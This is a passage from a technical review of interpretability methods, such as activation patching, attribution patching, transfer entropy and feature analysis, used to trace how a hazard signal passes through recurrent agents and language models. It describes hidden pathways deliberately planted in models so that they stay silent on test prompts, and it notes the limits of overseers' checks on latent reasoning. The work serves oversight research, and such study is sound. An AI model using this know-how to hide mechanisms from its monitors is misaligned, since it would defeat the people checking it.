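*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) shows how to narrow a patch from the whole hidden state to specific dimensions. Its recurrent agents typically explored for about 250 steps before their behaviour converged, but for only about 50 when started with a hidden state saved after convergence. The number stayed at about 50 when the researchers kept only the dimensions that a correlation analysis had singled out and randomised the rest. It returned to about 250 when they randomised the singled-out dimensions and kept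 the others. The same two tests could show which part of a hidden state carries a hazard.

### Breaking and rescuing

A patch can test whether a unit is necessary or sufficient for the safe action. To test necessity, the researcher puts the hazard-free value into the hazard episode and sees whether the safe action breaks down. To test sufficiency, the researcher puts the hazard value into the hazard-free episode and sees whether the safe action appears. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the second test a "rescue". Unit A passes both tests, but the results can differ when B depends on more than one unit, as these variants of the vehicle show.

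| Rule for B | Hazard removed from A | Hazard added to A |
|---|---|---|
| B copies A | does not brake | brakes |
| B is 1 if A or D is 1 | still brakes | brakes |
| B is 1 only if A and D are both 1 | does not brake | does not brake |

In the second variant, the necessity test misses A's importance because D is a backup. In the third, the sufficiency test misses A because D is also needed.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that the effect in the necessity test equals the effect in the sufficiency test plus an interaction with the rest of the network. The interaction is 0 in the original vehicle, −1 in the second variant and 1 in the third. They measured the interaction in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences that mention two people, repeat one name and should end with the other. Their metric was the logit difference, the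 gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names.

The attention head with the largest effect in the sufficiency test (2.575) ranked only 12th in the necessity test, because its interaction of −2.281 reduced its effect there to 0.294. Ranking by sufficiency underrated other heads. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 by necessity, but only one of them did by sufficiency.

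How well the two rankings agree depends on the pair of prompts. The rank correlation was 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural. It fell to 0.509 when the second prompt contained no repeated name, and to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. Hazard episodes could easily resemble the second case, because a spill may change much of what a robot sees.

Some components also compensate only after others fail. One backup head had an effect of 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 after the researchers patched the main heads. In another test, patching all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while patching only the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered it by about 4.8. With the circuit disabled, the remaining heads pushed the model toward the wrong name. A patch with no effect is therefore weak evidence that a unit is irrelevant.

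The choice of units affects how much compensation researchers see. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, deleted features that respond to a single word. For one family of sparse autoencoders, the word returned in 96–98% of cases to within a factor of two of its original rank among the model's predictions. Features from another family, trained on the same model, were much harder to replace.

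Both tests also work on sets of units, which reduces the problem of backups. Arora and colleagues measure a set's faithfulness by keeping the set and replacing everything else with averages, and its completeness by replacing the set and keeping everything else. On subject-verb agreement, around 200 neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored almost perfectly on both measures. That task takes place within a single sentence, so the result does not show that memory over many steps would be equally concentrated.

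### Pairs of units and single paths

Patching one unit at a time leaves some combinations of values untested. Suppose units A and B are both 0, and B depends on A. Setting A to 1 changes B to 1 as well, while setting B to 1 leaves A at 0. Neither patch tests what would happen with A at 1 and B held at 0.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculate how much this matters when the connections are linear. A third-degree formula in two units has ten coefficients, but single patches can determine only seven independent combinations of them. For five units the figures are 56 and 16, so 71.4% of the possibilities remain untested.

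Patching two units together reveals their interaction more strongly than patching one at a time. In 171 of 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, the mean-square interaction signal was more than ten times as large with joint patches as with single patches. But the interaction may be small. In the name-completion circuit, changing an upstream head altered the effect of a downstream head by a median of only 2.62%. Kadu and colleagues treat this result as exploratory.

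Path patching changes what one unit passes to a single receiver, whereas patching the whole unit changes what all its receivers get. In the vehicle, A at step 5 feeds both A and B at step 6. If only B receives the flipped value, B is wrong at step 6 but correct again at step 7, and the vehicle brakes. If only A receives it, A stays wrong and the vehicle does not brake. The connection from A to itself therefore keeps the information, and the connection from A to B affects the decision only at the last transfer.

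### States the network never visits

After the researcher flips A at step 5, A is 0 and D is 1, a combination that never occurs in normal operation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that such combinations are hard to avoid. Suppose a pair of units normally stays within a distance r of its average. Measured from that average, (r, 0) and (0, r) are both normal states. Combining the first unit's value from the first state with the second unit's value from the second gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the average.

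Grant and colleagues call such a state harmless if the difference does not affect what the later layers compute, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that the network does not normally use. Suppose the vehicle also had a fault check that stopped it whenever A and D differed. The check would never be triggered in an ordinary episode. But if the researcher set D to 1 in a hazard-free episode, the check would stop the vehicle, and D would seem sufficient for braking.

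In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways of this kind in four language models. The pathways were silent on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen could turn the pathways off to tell which of about 1.4 million interventions depended on them.

Rejecting patches that lie far from the network's natural states worked poorly as a safeguard. On a task about gendered pronouns, distance to the nearest natural state was worse than guessing at identifying successes that depended on a planted pathway, with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) instead flags patches by Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the natural spread of the activations. Liu and Chen found that this distance gave inconsistent results across models and tasks.

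Liu and Chen got better results from a check further downstream. They limited every later neuron to the range it covers in natural runs with the same output, and measured how much of the decision remained. This identified the misleading successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC on the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70.

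The problem seems to be less common in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30% for one task, but the pair had trained that intervention to succeed and barred it from using the most likely genuine direction. In general, trained interventions readily found planted pathways, so researchers who patch along a trained direction have more reason to worry than those who swap in recorded activations.

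### When the episode continues differently

A patched agent may act differently and then see different things. If flipping a robot's memory at step 5 sends it down another aisle, it may not brake at step 10 only because that aisle has no spill. Researchers can let the agent run freely to measure the full consequences of the patch, or force it to repeat its original actions to isolate the effect inside the network.

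The same choice arises with generated text. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* patches one token and lets the model write freely afterward. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) studies models that solve arithmetic problems in written steps, known as chain-of-thought. To keep the text from diverging, it holds the context fixed and lets the model generate only the target token. Patching the activations for the written reasoning changed the final answer, but patching those for the original problem did not. Each step depended mainly on the one before it.

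The agent's action is the best thing to measure in hazard tracing, because Sun and Kazakov found that a patch can change a later probe reading without changing what the agent does. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) measured the action in two Qwen agents that were about to issue a command to move a file. By design, later mentions of the file never stated whether it was locked.

Patching text from the first observation had the largest effect in earlier layers, while patching later turns had the largest effect in the middle layers. This would be consistent with attention heads copying information from early text into later tokens partway through the network. At the last token of the prompt, patching only a direction fitted to the choice of action reproduced most of the effect of a full patch. Patching directions fitted to read out the file's state reproduced at most 0.02 of that effect, so the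 agent hardly relied on them to act.

In these agents, a patch to one token may also have no effect because later tokens can still read the hazard from the context.

### Patching hidden reasoning steps

Some language models use latent chain-of-thought, in which the model feeds hidden states back into itself for several steps before it answers, instead of writing out its reasoning. This makes latent chain-of-thought a useful test case for memory across steps, although the information carried concerns a reasoning problem rather than a hazard.

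In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) patched two kinds of such models. Coconut uses its final hidden state as the input to the next step. CODI learns to match the hidden states of a model that reasons in text. The team used both with three underlying models, or backbones: GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. Every model had six hidden steps. The team set one step to zero at a time, let the model recompute the later steps and recorded the answer.

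The flip rate is the share of answers that changed, whether for better or worse. On GSM8K, which contains school math problems, it reached 0.1 to 0.2 or more for several backbones. On CommonsenseQA, which contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it mostly stayed below 0.1. Coconut models generally had higher flip rates than CODI models, and stronger backbones had lower ones. The rates also varied between steps, and several models were most sensitive at the middle steps.

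Most answers survived the loss of any single step. The steps may still matter, since each later step can draw on all the earlier ones and may compensate for the missing one. The control model in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) keeps Coconut's slots for hidden steps but fills them with learned inputs instead of earlier hidden states. Zeroing a slot in that model would show how much disruption occurs when no state passes from step to step.

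Li and colleagues also checked whether the results depended on using zero as the replacement value. For one CODI model, they compared zero with the overall average, the average for that step, and three kinds of random noise. Weaker replacements changed fewer answers, but the pattern across steps was similar.

To find out where the influence of each step went, the team zeroed step t and stopped the model at a later step s. They then fed it the correct answer token by token and recorded the probabilities it gave for each token. The influence of t on s is the average divergence between these probabilities and those from the unpatched run:

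W_{t,s} = average of D(p_s ‖ p_s after do(h_t = 0)).

Six steps give 15 such values, which form the influence matrix. For comparison, the team split the written reasoning of ordinary models into up to six steps and applied the same procedure to the hidden state at the end of each step.

On GSM8K, at least 60% of the influence in written reasoning was between neighbouring steps, so the strongest links formed something close to a chain. In the latent models, the strongest links often skipped steps. Coconut tended to link early steps directly to the last one, while CODI's links varied more between backbones.

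The toy vehicle is a reason to be cautious about these skips. Flipping A at step 5 changes the braking decision at step 10, but A at step 5 feeds only A and B at step 6. A matrix built from such patches would contain a link from step 5 to step 10, even though the influence passes through every step in between. W also measures changes in the answer, not in the hidden state at step s, so an early change may not show up in W until the model is close to answering. To show that influence bypasses the intermediate steps, a researcher would have to hold them at their original values while patching the early one.

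Written reasoning may also seem more local than it is, because zeroing the hidden state at the end of a step leaves that step's words available to later steps. Still, the same measure showed a clear difference between the two kinds of model. An overseer who checks only neighbouring steps could therefore miss much of what a latent model carries forward.

The step at which a model appeared to settle on an answer also depended on how the answer was read. On yes-or-no questions, the answer probabilities favoured one side from an early step, but a probe of the hidden states still found support for both answers until a sharp drop at the last step. Li and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing may have produced unnatural states, and that they changed only one step at a time in models fixed at six steps.

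### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a new run for every unit, step and pair of episodes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes that detailed patching therefore takes a lot of compute in large models. Sun and Kazakov recorded 332,800 numbers per token, and patching each one would take that many runs for a single token.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each unit's value. Software calculates the gradient for every unit in one backward pass through the network. The estimated effect is

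gradient × (new value − old value).

The estimate is exact if the output responds to the unit in a straight line. It can be far off when the response flattens. Suppose that a trained vehicle brakes with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^{−(10B − 5)}).

When B is 1, p is 0.993 and the gradient is only 0.066, because the probability can hardly rise any further. The estimated effect of changing B to 0 is therefore −0.066, while the true effect is −0.987, about 15 times as large. Measuring 10B − 5, the quantity inside the exponent, would solve the problem here, which is one reason researchers often use logit differences instead of probabilities. Using logits does not help when the flattening happens inside the network.

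*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that the gradient at the starting point barely reflects how large an attention head's weight could become. For example, if a head gives the hazard text a weight of 0.001, the text's matching score has to rise by about ln 1000, or 6.9, before the weight becomes large.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the estimates with exact patches. They also tested a correction that adds a term for the curvature of the response, and a version that splits the patch into five smaller changes and corrects each one. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

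| Model | Task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five smaller corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | comparing numbers | 7.4 | 0.6 | no result |
| GPT-2 | completing names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | completing names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M | completing names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Pythia-410M | recalling facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

The correction needs two backward passes per component instead of one, and the five-part version needs ten. It helps greatly in some cases but barely helps with factual recall, and in one case the single correction overshot and doubled the error. In the braking example, the correction moves the estimate from −0.066 to −0.39, which is still less than half the true effect.

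Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded to the patch. The patched neuron's curvature was almost unrelated to the error, so inspecting that neuron does not show whether its estimate is sound. Zhang and Wang instead flag an estimate when the correction is large relative to the estimate. In Pythia-410M, one threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. In GPT-2, correcting only the flagged components gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28% of the computation.

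Other methods change how the gradient is calculated. Integrated gradients averages it over several points between the old value and the new one, which took Arora and colleagues ten backward passes. They got better results in almost all settings with RelP, which needs only one backward pass and treats the network's nonlinear operations as linear during that pass.

Another option is to combine the estimates with a few exact patches. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many of the estimates' errors on the same prompt have the same sign. They patched a small sample of components exactly and used the median error to correct the estimates for components they had not patched. They used the remaining exact patches on the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared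 with using the same running time only to patch the components with the largest estimates.

A component's error also tends to recur across prompts for the same task. Zhang and colleagues used errors learned from earlier prompts to reduce the error of average effects in a fact-completion task by 75% to 79%, without any exact patches on the new prompts. They project that within a few thousand prompts, this saves more computation than learning the errors requires. An overseer who tests for the same hazard in thousands of simulated episodes could benefit, but for a single accident, patching the most likely units exactly would take less computation.

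## How well the measures match known wiring and measured interventions

A directed measure would save a lot of work if it identified the units worth patching. A few teams have tested whether such measures do this on systems whose wiring they knew or whose parts they could remove, and the answer depends heavily on the system.

### Evolved circuits with known wiring

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019), in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, tested transfer entropy on small networks that they evolved in simulation and called brains. Each brain had 16 neurons with values of 0 or 1, and logic gates that each read two neurons and wrote the result to a neuron. In one task, a brain had to tell which way an object was moving, using the readings of two sensors at two successive moments. In the other, it had to tell which of five directions a sound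 came from, using the delay between two ears. Both tasks require a little memory, because a brain has to hold an early input until a later one arrives. The 100 evolutionary runs per task yielded 98 perfect motion detectors and 71 perfect sound locators.

They first calculated the transfer entropy for each type of gate when its inputs, X and Y, are independent fair coin tosses. The table shows the values for three of the 16 types, in bits.

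| Gate | Output is 1 when | Entropy of output | Transfer entropy from X | Transfer entropy from Y | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | X is 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | X and Y are both 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| XOR | X and Y differ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For six of the 16 gates, including COPY, the two transfer entropies account for the whole output. Eight gates, including AND, fall short by the same amount. The transfer entropies completely miss the influence of both inputs only for XOR and XNOR, as they do for E and F in the toy vehicle.

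How much information transfer entropy misses therefore depends on which gates a brain uses. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami removed gates one at a time to find those each brain needed, then added up the table's values for them. In the average motion-detecting brain, transfer entropy would capture 3.31 bits and miss 1.33, or 29% of the total. In the average sound-locating brain, it would capture 3.95 bits and miss 2.39, or 38%.

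The two researchers then recorded every neuron while each brain handled every possible input, without noise. Each state depended only on the one before, so one past value per neuron was the correct history length. Few studies will ever have better data. They calculated the transfer entropy for every pair of neurons and counted any value above zero as a link.

To find the true links, the researchers combined the wiring with the complete logic of each brain and left out inputs that never changed a neuron's value. They call this ground truth approximate because several gates could write to the same neuron.

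| | Motion detection | Sound localization |
|---|---|---|
| True links that transfer entropy found (hit rate) | 69.8% | 80.9% |
| Unlinked pairs that it flagged (false-alarm rate) | 6.4% | 15.0% |
| Hits per brain | 13.1 | 21.5 |
| False alarms per brain | 15.2 | 34.4 |

Transfer entropy found most of the true links, but more than half of the links it reported were false. Some ran backwards, from a neuron to its source. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami suggest that repeating signals can cause this by creating accidental correlations. They attribute the missed links to gates whose outputs don't reveal their inputs.

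The toy vehicle gives a similar result. At step 2, transfer entropy is positive for four of its 30 ordered pairs: A to B, A to G, D to B and D to G. Only A to B is a real connection, and the other two real connections, E to G and F to G, are not among the four. The hit rate is one in three, and the false-alarm rate is three in 27.

Finding a neuron's immediate sources is also easier than finding the delayed influences that hazard tracing usually involves. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami point out that an event can influence a decision much later, and that capturing that influence with transfer entropy takes a more careful analysis.

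### When true links are rare

Even a 15% false-alarm rate can produce many false links, because it applies to all the unlinked pairs, which usually far outnumber the linked ones. The figures for sound localization imply that about 27 of the 256 pairs in each brain, or roughly 10%, were true links. In a large agent, the connections that matter for one hazard are probably a much smaller share.

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 pairs are true links and that the rates from the sound task apply:

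- Of the 100 linked pairs, 80.9% are flagged, which gives 81 hits.
- Of the 9,900 unlinked pairs, 15.0% are flagged, which gives 1,485 false alarms.

Of the 1,566 flagged pairs, 81 (about 5%) are real. With the rates from the motion task, about 10% would be real. At the sound task's hit rate, half of the flagged pairs would be real if the false-alarm rate fell to about 0.8%.

Such a list would be almost useless as a map of the network, but it could still help a researcher decide what to patch. Testing its 1,566 pairs would take less than a sixth of the work of testing all 10,000 and would find 81 of the 100 true links. The researcher would miss the other 19 links, and with them probably most of the units that carry the hazard only in combination.

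Raising the threshold above zero reduces false alarms but also loses true links. It does not remove false links created by duplicates, such as the one from D to B, which can score as high as real ones. The rates come from small logic circuits and could be quite different in a network trained by gradient descent.

### Message flow and the effect of pruning

A real connection may make no difference to what an agent does, so it is more useful for an overseer to know whether a measure predicts the effect of removing a connection. Venkatesh and colleagues tested this in 2021 for their message-specific flow, using networks that had learned an unwanted bias. They followed two messages through each network, the correct answer and a protected attribute such as a person's sex. They then pruned (weakened or removed) connections and measured how accuracy and bias changed. Bias here means how well someone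 could guess the attribute from the network's output.

The first data set contained 10,000 invented cases with three features, two of which depended on the attribute. The team trained 100 networks, each with one hidden layer of three neurons, on half of the cases and measured the flows on the other half. Each network started from different random weights.

To estimate a flow, they trained a classifier to guess the message from the neurons' activity. If the message is a fair coin toss and the classifier is right with probability a, the activity contains at least

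1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a) bits.

An accuracy of 90% implies at least 0.53 bits of information. All the analyses together took more than 11 hours with this method. A formula that assumes Gaussian variables took less than two minutes, but it gave erratic results on the synthetic data, where some relations were nonlinear.

In one experiment, the team removed one connection at a time and measured the drop in bias. The table shows the correlation between that drop and the connection's flow of information about the attribute. A value of 1 would mean that flow predicted the drop perfectly.

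| Data | Hidden neurons | First layer of connections tested | Last layer of connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented cases | 3 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Census records | 3 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Census records | 6 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 0.04 | −0.12 |

In the earlier layers of the small networks, flow predicted the effect of cutting a connection moderately well, with a correlation of 0.62, which accounts for 38% of the variation in effect. It did poorly in the last layer. The team thinks this is because the two output neurons held the same information, so cutting a connection to one left the other intact.

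The digit network had to separate the digits 4 and 9 from 5 and 8, and the unwanted attribute was whether the digit was odd or even. Flow hardly predicted the effect of removing a connection. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that removing one connection rarely matters in a network with 30 hidden neurons. If so, the poor fit reflects the choice to test connections one at a time as well as any weakness in the measure. Modern agents are far larger, so the same problem would probably be worse in them.

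Pruning several connections or neurons together worked better. The team gradually weakened those with the most information about the attribute relative to information about the correct answer. On the invented data, this reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 2. When they used the opposite ranking, accuracy fell and bias rose. On the census data, pruning at random gave results between those of the two rankings, which is good evidence that the flows helped predict the effects of pruning. The digit network followed the same trend, although the team had to prune more of it.

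These averages do not guarantee anything about an individual unit. As unit D and the maintenance switch showed earlier, a unit can have a large flow and no effect, or an effect and no flow. In the paper's version of the switch, M is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and W is 0 or −2 with equal probability, regardless of M. A neuron adds the two and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Its output equals M when W is 0, and is always 0 when W is −2. This is an AND gate, so the output contains 0.31 bits of information about M. W contains no information about M, even in combination with M, since M already reveals everything. Yet removing W raises the output's information about M from 0.31 bits to 1 bit.

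These networks were feedforward, meaning that each calculation ran once from input to output and kept no state for the next. The messages were also fixed attributes of each input rather than hazards the network had to remember. The relay knockouts described earlier, which used recurrent networks, tested memory more directly.

### A microprocessor as a test case

Removing a part can also mislead, although it is often treated as the standard for judging a measure. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. Engineers understand the chip completely, and a simulator reproduces the state of every transistor and wire. The chip ran three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which stood in for an animal's behaviours.

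The pair disabled the chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two of the games. These transistors perform simple operations, such as adding two bits, that one game needs when it starts and another does not, so the result doesn't show that any transistor is specific to Donkey Kong.

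The same mistake is possible with hazards. If a robot with one unit disabled no longer brakes for spills but still brakes for boxes, the unit may hold information about spills, or it may do some arithmetic that only the spill episodes require. Jonas and Kording suggest that their experiment would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. For a robot, the equivalent is a pair of episodes that differ only in the hazard.

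Granger causality gave mixed results on the same chip. Applied to the combined activity of whole regions, it correctly showed that the registers, which store numbers in use, influence the accumulator, which collects results. The accumulator also influences the registers, but in some games the method did not detect this.

Jonas and Kording conclude that the methods revealed interesting structure in the chip but would not explain how it processes information, even with unlimited data. An overseer who wants to know which units hold a warning needs much less than such an explanation, and can find those units without understanding the rest of the agent.

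Backup mechanisms also interfere with Granger causality analysis. Brain circuits keep working even when their properties change considerably. *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* (Srinivasan and Stevens, 2011) discusses a study by Kispersky and colleagues, which found that the mechanisms behind this robustness make Granger analysis fail. Trained networks have backups too, as the patching results from GPT-2 showed.

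### Networks trained to predict

Granger causality and transfer entropy both compare predictions, so it might be possible to skip them and read influences directly from a network trained to predict. Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026) started from this hope in *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*. They trained a state-space model, a type of recurrent network, to predict the next values of several time series. They then multiplied its output weights by its input weights to get one number for each ordered pair of series, and took that number as the strength of influence. In early tests, these numbers seemed to recover the true influences reliably.

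The result did not hold under better controls. A plain linear model did as well as the network or better on all six simulated data sets. Tuned lasso, a regression method that sets weak coefficients to zero, was usually better still. The network found the influences more accurately than standard regressions in only six of 48 comparisons, and it never made better predictions.

The cleanest benchmark is Lorenz-96, a simulated system whose equations specify every influence. With ten variables and 1,500 time steps, ordinary Granger causality scored an AUROC of 0.979 on it, compared with 0.722 for the state-space model. This is probably the most favourable result for a directed measure in any of these tests. Lorenz-96 lacks the two conditions that cause the most trouble in hazard tracing, which are variables that stop changing and variables that copy each other. AUROC also does not depend on how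 rare true links are, so when they are rare, most of the links that a high-scoring measure flags can still be false.

On real data, the ranking of methods depended on which links were counted as true. Lade and colleagues first listed six true links between climate indices, and Granger causality ranked first of six methods with a score of 0.819. Two of those links were between El Niño and the Southern Oscillation Index, which they consider the same physical signal with opposite signs. After they removed these two, Granger causality fell to last place, at 0.605. A test on an agent could go wrong in the same way if its list of true links included one between a neuron and a probe reading calculated from that neuron. Any method would find that link, which would inflate the score.

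Lade and colleagues also found a flaw in their own test of interventions. Adding data from interventions had seemed to give their network a clear advantage over lasso in all 12 settings, but the larger size of the combined data set explained about 60% of the effect. With standard interventions, which hold a variable at a constant value, the advantage was significant in only three settings. It remained stable only when the team gave the variable a new random value at every step, and Granger causality also benefited from those data. When patched runs are added to recordings from an agent, the result therefore needs to be compared with one from an equally large set of unpatched runs.

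The variables that help predict an outcome are likely to differ from those that cause it. *Causal Local States* (2026) explains that some true links barely affect a forecast, while a hidden common cause can make a variable useful for prediction even if it doesn't affect the target. A network trained to predict B in the toy vehicle could likewise rely on D instead of A.

Networks trained on prediction can learn about causes. In *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, a small transformer learned to answer counterfactual questions about simulated causal systems, even systems for which its training data included interventions but no counterfactual questions. This is not evidence that a forecaster's weights show which series influences which, because the researchers decoded the transformer's model of each system from its activations rather than its weights, and its training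 data described interventions.

### Features in language models

Language models lack a known wiring diagram of concepts, so researchers have to check proposed links between features by intervening. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* for sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. For each prompt, they selected the most active features in every layer. They drew an arrow between two features in neighbouring layers if their activity correlated above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. After they dropped features that are active in many unrelated texts, separate groups of connected features remained.

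Some groups corresponded to a concept, such as China, and others to a relation, such as "capital city". The team tested a group by setting its features to zero and amplifying another group. If the prompt asked for China's capital, for example, they zeroed the China group and amplified the Nigeria group to see whether the model would answer "Abuja". The table shows how often the model gave the intended answer.

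| Questions about | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translations | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb forms | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For the country questions, intervening on only the most influential feature of each group lowered the three rates to 83%, 83% and 75%, so a group of features was a better unit than a single one. The groups were also fairly specific, since removing those for one country question left the answers to other country questions intact. Removing the verb groups, however, reduced accuracy to 63% on other verb questions and 73% on country questions.

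These success rates are weaker evidence for the correlations than they seem, because they cover only groups that Deng and colleagues chose by hand, partly by removing each group and looking at what changed. Usually only two or three of the groups found for a prompt had much effect on the answer, and the study does not report how often a high correlation alone identifies a group that matters. An arrow between layers may also mean only that the residual stream carried the same information forward unchanged.

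A comparison with random groups of features would help, as *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) shows. The researchers removed features that seemed important for learning from examples in a prompt, and separately removed random sets of the same size and similar activity. Removing the chosen features lowered accuracy in all 12 tests, each time by more than removing the random sets did on average.

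Scores computed from recordings alone can differ greatly from the effects measured by intervention. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the weight that a probe gives a feature with the estimated effect of steering that feature. For features chosen by one common type of score, the median effect was 2.8% to 4.6% of the size of the weight, depending on the model. A probe can also miss an effect if the intervention changes tokens that the probe does not read. This is a risk in hazard tracing because the hazard often appears many tokens before the action.

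*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that an autoencoder feature may match a known feature's direction exactly but never activate when the concept is present. So it recommends also removing the feature and dividing the change in its target by the average change in everything else. A ratio near 1 indicates that the removal caused general damage rather than a specific effect on the target.

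### Links between features over time

Deng and colleagues used layer depth as their clock, so their groups show how a model answers one prompt rather than what it remembers. Tracing a hazard requires links across tokens. Song, Sun and colleagues, in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025), train a sparse autoencoder that learns such links along with the features. If z_t is the list of feature activities at token t, their model is

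z_t = B₁z_{t−1} + B₂z_{t−2} + … + Mz_t + noise.

Each matrix B gives the influence of earlier features on later ones, much like the coefficients in a Granger regression. M gives the links between features at the same token.

The method recovered the correct matrices from simulated data, and it recovered the underlying variables well even when there were 1,024 of them. Song and colleagues then tested it on activations from Pythia-160M, another small language model, using text with an obvious pattern. In American legal rulings, for instance, "appeals" near the start is often followed by "affirmed" near the end. They measured how far the coefficient for the expected link stood out from the rest. For legal text, it was about 20 standard deviations from zero, compared with 0.5 for a regression on ordinary autoencoder features.

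In general text, with delays of up to 20 tokens, the method also linked nationalities such as "Japanese" to nouns that tend to follow them, such as "brands". The team judged these links by whether they made sense and did not test them by removing the earlier feature.

The link's plausibility is weak evidence that one feature influences the other, because the text itself activates both. A network that processed every token in isolation would show the same link between "appeals" and "affirmed", because the words appear in that order. Removing the first feature and checking whether the second changes would show whether the link is causal.

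The paper's theorem also does not cover a unit that remembers a hazard perfectly. An earlier version of the paper relied on an existing theorem about when such links are recoverable. In the final version, Song and colleagues explain that this theorem does not apply to linear models, and they prove a different one. The new theorem assumes stable dynamics, in which every disturbance eventually fades, and fresh noise in each feature at every token. Unit A in the toy vehicle violates both assumptions, since it receives no noise and never loses its value.

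### What each design can show about an agent

The studies differ in what they compared a measure with, and therefore in what they can tell someone who wants to trace a hazard.

| Study | Compared with | Memory between steps | Question it can answer about an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tehrani-Saleh and Adami | Wiring and logic | Brief | How many of the flagged links are real? |
| Venkatesh and colleagues | Effects of pruning | None | Do units with more flow have more effect? |
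| Jonas and Kording | A complete design | Yes | Does removing a part reveal its function? |
| Lade and colleagues | Known equations, for Lorenz-96 | Yes | Do a forecaster's weights show influence? |
| Deng and colleagues | Effects of removing and amplifying features | Within one prompt | Does a group of features control an answer? |
| Song and colleagues | Simulated data and plausibility | Up to 20 tokens | Which features tend to follow which? |

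No study in the table measured the flow of a named message through an agent with memory and then checked it by intervening at each step. That test is practical in a small agent. For a recurrent agent with 128 units and ten-step episodes, it would take 1,280 patches for each pair of episodes with and without a hazard, or 128,000 for 100 pairs. The researcher could then calculate hit and false-alarm rates for any directed measure, using the measured effect on braking as the standard. Some patches would have to change two units at once, because patching one at a time could miss the effects of units like E and F. There are 8,128 pairs of units at each step, so the researcher would probably test only a sample of them.

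## A procedure that screens units and then patches them

Patching every unit at every step is practical with 128 units and ten steps, but the cost grows quickly. With 2,000 units, 50 steps and 100 pairs of episodes with and without a hazard, it takes

2,000 × 50 × 100 = 10 million runs.

The units and steps form 100,000 sites, where a site is one unit at one step. Patching every site on 100 pairs would take 10 million runs, or 116 days of computing at one second per run. If a directed measure could first screen the sites and pick out the most promising 1%, patching those 1,000 sites on the same pairs would take 100,000 runs, or about 28 hours. Patching would rule out the measure's false alarms, but the researcher would still have to find out how many carriers the measure missed.

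### From labels to patches

A researcher could combine the two stages as follows:

1. Label each episode by whether the hazard occurred, and choose the later action that should depend on it. Spread hazards evenly across tasks and places.
2. Start each pair of episodes from the same saved state, and count steps from the moment when the hazard appears in one of them.
3. Measure the message-specific flow at each site, with the hazard label as the message.
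4. Shuffle the labels between episodes and repeat the calculation, to see what scores chance produces.
5. Group units whose recordings are nearly identical, and shortlist all of a group or none of it.
6. Write down the shortlist and the smallest effect that will count.
7. Patch the shortlisted sites on fresh episodes.
8. Patch a random sample of the rejected sites in the same way.
9. Report the false-alarm rate and the miss rate.

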